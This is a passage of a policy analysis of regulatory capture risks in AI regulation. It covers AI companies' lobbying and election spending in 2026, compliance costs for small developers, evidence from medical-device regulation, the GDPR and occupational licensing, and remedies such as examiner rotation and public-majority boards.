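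Most of the experts interviewed did not think that American AI policy had been captured. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before the United States had any general-purpose AI rules to enforce, so they are better evidence of how companies seek influence than of how often companies succeed.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 examples of 27 patterns that they associate with capture. The most common patterns included claims that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or disputed interpretations of existing laws. A company's claim that a rule would stifle innovation may be true, and by Carpenter and Moss's standard it is evidence of capture only if it moved policy away from the public interest.

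In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times and public filings. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any large technology company.

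Election spending is far larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterm elections of November 2026. That is 18 times the current annual budget of the government's AI testing centre.

The donors disagree about regulation. The largest network, Leading the Future, gets much of its money from an OpenAI executive and from investors in the company. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a campaign by groups with backers like these to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who propose them. A rival network, Public First, supports regulation and has received money from Anthropic.

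The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primary elections, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept. Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature, lost. But in November, most of the Republicans whom AI groups had backed lost too, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Election results may understate the money's effect, because a legislator who saw $21.3 million spent on one race might decide not to write an AI bill at all.

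### What a fixed cost does to a small company

A rule can exclude competitors even if nobody intended it to. Suppose the testing, legal work and record-keeping required for a licence cost every company $5 million a year. That would be 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, and 10 per cent for a company with $50 million. The smaller company would have to charge more, accept lower profits or leave the market.

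Sam Peltzman, whose study of drug regulation found large losses to patients, argues that rules that may do good overall can still burden small firms more than large ones. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he notes that established drug companies can bear the cost of approval far better than small innovators can, and that the banking rules of 2010 led many smaller banks to close.

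Most laws for frontier models avoid the worst of this by exempting smaller companies.

| Yearly revenue | $5 million as a share of revenue | Would the FRONTIER Act require a yearly audit? |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | No, because revenue must exceed $50 million |
| $500 million | 1% | Yes, if the company has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | Yes, under the same condition |

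A company that has just reached the bill's spending threshold has spent an average of $333 million a year on AI development. Another $5 million would add 1.5 per cent to that, which is unlikely to put the company out of business. The cost of computing power keeps far more companies from developing frontier AI than an audit would.

Exempting small developers also creates problems. A company just below the threshold has a reason to stay there. If it earns a profit of 10 cents on each dollar of sales, it needs another $50 million in sales to cover $5 million in compliance costs. An exempt company may have to meet the standard anyway if its customers insist on a certificate. And a small developer with a dangerous model would escape the checks. An agency could instead test small companies' models for free and charge every developer a levy of, say, 0.1 per cent of revenue. A company with $10 billion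 in revenue would then pay $10 million, and one with $50 million would pay $50,000.

Delay may hurt a newcomer more than fees do. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and has $60 million in the bank would use up half its money during a three-month review. An established rival could keep selling its previous model while it waited.

Rules based on how customers use a product are more likely to burden small companies, because even a small company can make a high-risk product. Renda and colleagues estimate that the quality-management system required by the EU would cost up to €330,000, which is about a third of annual sales for a maker of hiring software with a turnover of €1 million. The EU does not exempt small companies from this requirement.

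### Evidence from medicine, privacy law and licensed occupations

CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm*, an article by a health-care lawyer and an investment adviser, argues that the FDA is concentrating the market for medical AI. It cites estimates that a digital health start-up should expect to spend $75,000 to $250,000 on basic regulatory and security work, and more than $500,000 if its product needs FDA clearance. Hospitals also prefer suppliers that seem likely to stay on good terms with the regulator.

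The article does not name the analyses behind these estimates or compare the market with an unregulated one. Entry has clearly not stopped, since the FDA had authorised about 1,450 medical devices with AI by the end of 2025, and the total had roughly doubled every two to three years. Large companies' products were not obviously safer. A study cited in the article found that publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90 per cent of the recalls. Their devices may have been more widely used, which would give faults more chances to appear.

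Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, provides a better test because it took effect on a known date in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms. A week after enforcement began, websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17 per cent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall change had faded by the end of the year, although it lasted among advertising suppliers.

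Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found a larger effect in a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. The study mainly compared the store before and after the law, so other changes in the store could explain part of the fall. Some of the apps that left may also have misused people's data, in which case their departure was part of the law's purpose.

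Occupational licensing has the longest record. Stigler tested his theory of regulation on 11 American occupations, including barbers, lawyers and nurses, by recording the year each state first licensed them. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it was large or concentrated in cities, because its members could organise more easily. Nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant and in the expected direction. Stigler called the results "not robust" and blamed crude data.

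Researchers have since measured the effects of licensing more convincingly than its motives. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung (2019) compared workers on either side of state borders where one state required a licence and the other did not, and found that licensing reduced the number of people in an occupation by an average of 17 to 27 per cent. Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied an online market for home repairs and found that stricter licensing was associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with more satisfied customers.

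These studies are good evidence that licences can restrict entry without improving the service customers notice, but weaker evidence about dangers customers cannot see. A homeowner may give an electrician a five-star review years before bad wiring starts a fire, and a chatbot's satisfied users would not know whether it had helped someone else plan an attack.

### Why the largest laboratories ask for regulation

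In 2023, after Sam Altman asked the Senate to introduce AI licensing, several researchers accused the large laboratories of acting in their own interest. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were lobbying to capture the regulation of the industry. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, said that some large companies were stirring up fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that licensing would concentrate the market and might even make AI less safe, because a flaw in one dominant model could spread to many products.

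The three 2026 plans revived this suspicion. Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Some critics have commercial interests too. Meta was publishing its models' weights when LeCun made his accusation, and Ng invests in AI start-ups. Narayanan and Kapoor are academics with no obvious commercial stake.

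Defenders of regulation reply that these companies have often fought binding rules. In 2022 OpenAI asked European officials not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk by default. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on the largest developers. By June 2026 Altman was urging Congress to reject mandatory pre-release approval. Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, also writes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out.

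This record counts against the theory that the laboratories want strict licences to exclude rivals. It fits the other common fear, that they want rules too weak to constrain them. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would place its heaviest duties only on the largest companies, the opposite of what a plan to exclude small competitors would do. But it would also stop states from imposing stricter duties on those companies. Critics who suspect capture have a better case against the limit on states than against the audits.

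Large companies would also keep their power if AI were left unregulated. They would still choose their own tests, decide how much risk to impose on other people and buy computing power that few competitors can afford. Tom Wheeler, writing for Brookings, accepts much of the argument against licences. At the FCC, he saw broadcasters get the public duties attached to their licences weakened or removed, while the licences kept protecting them from competition. He concludes that Congress should create an AI agency and give it standards to enforce on everyone, instead of licensing a few companies.

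Ball warns that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, who may lose business to AI, could press a regulator to restrict it, a danger that both sides tend to overlook. A medical association might demand that a doctor approve every answer a health chatbot gives, and present this as a safety rule. The railways used truck weight limits in the same way.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

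Some of the best evidence on rotating examiners comes from American banks with state charters, many of which are examined by federal and state regulators in turn on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) used this schedule to compare how the two treated the same banks, and found that federal examiners downgraded them almost twice as often. A bank with only state examiners might therefore never have heard about some of its problems. An AI agency could rotate team leaders every three years and keep the other examiners in place, so that the team kept some of what it had learned about a developer.

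**Published decisions.** Publicity seems to help weaker interests. Moss and Carpenter cite findings that mine safety officials enforced the rules more aggressively after well-publicised disasters, and that members of Congress in the early twentieth century were more likely to change their votes after journalists exposed a problem. Written reasons for decisions also give courts something to review. But most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study doubted that disclosure alone would be enough to limit the industry's influence.

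Marc Law and Cheryl Long (2012) studied American states that restrict the jobs their utility regulators can take after leaving office. Regulators in those states were less likely to move to private companies, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. An AI agency would have particular trouble with this trade-off, because it must recruit from a small pool of specialists who earn more elsewhere. It could bar examiners only from working for developers they had recently examined, rather than from the whole industry, and pay them during the waiting period.

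**Funded public advocates.** Many American states pay an official to argue for consumers when an electricity company wants to raise its prices. Daniel Schwarcz, whose research Moss and Carpenter summarise, concludes that these programmes work best when the advocates have a clear shared purpose, public legitimacy and expertise. A public advocate in AI licensing would therefore need technical staff and access to test results. The evidence comes mostly from case studies, so it can't show how much difference an advocate would make.

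**Public-majority boards.** North Carolina's dental board shows why a board's membership matters. Dentists held six of its eight seats, and it sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates can be liable under antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. A majority of public members might have prevented the letters, but there is little evidence that such majorities improve enforcement. FINRA has one, and its enforcement record is mixed. Congress would also have to define "public member", since a retired AI executive who owns shares in his old company might otherwise qualify.

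A sunset clause ends a law or an agency on a set date unless legislators renew it. Many American states have required periodic reviews of their licensing boards since the 1970s, but Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons (2015) found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Each renewal also gives companies a chance to bargain for weaker rules. Congress could instead put expiry dates on individual technical requirements, such as a computing threshold, and make the agency permanent. Companies could then challenge an outdated requirement without threatening the agency's existence.
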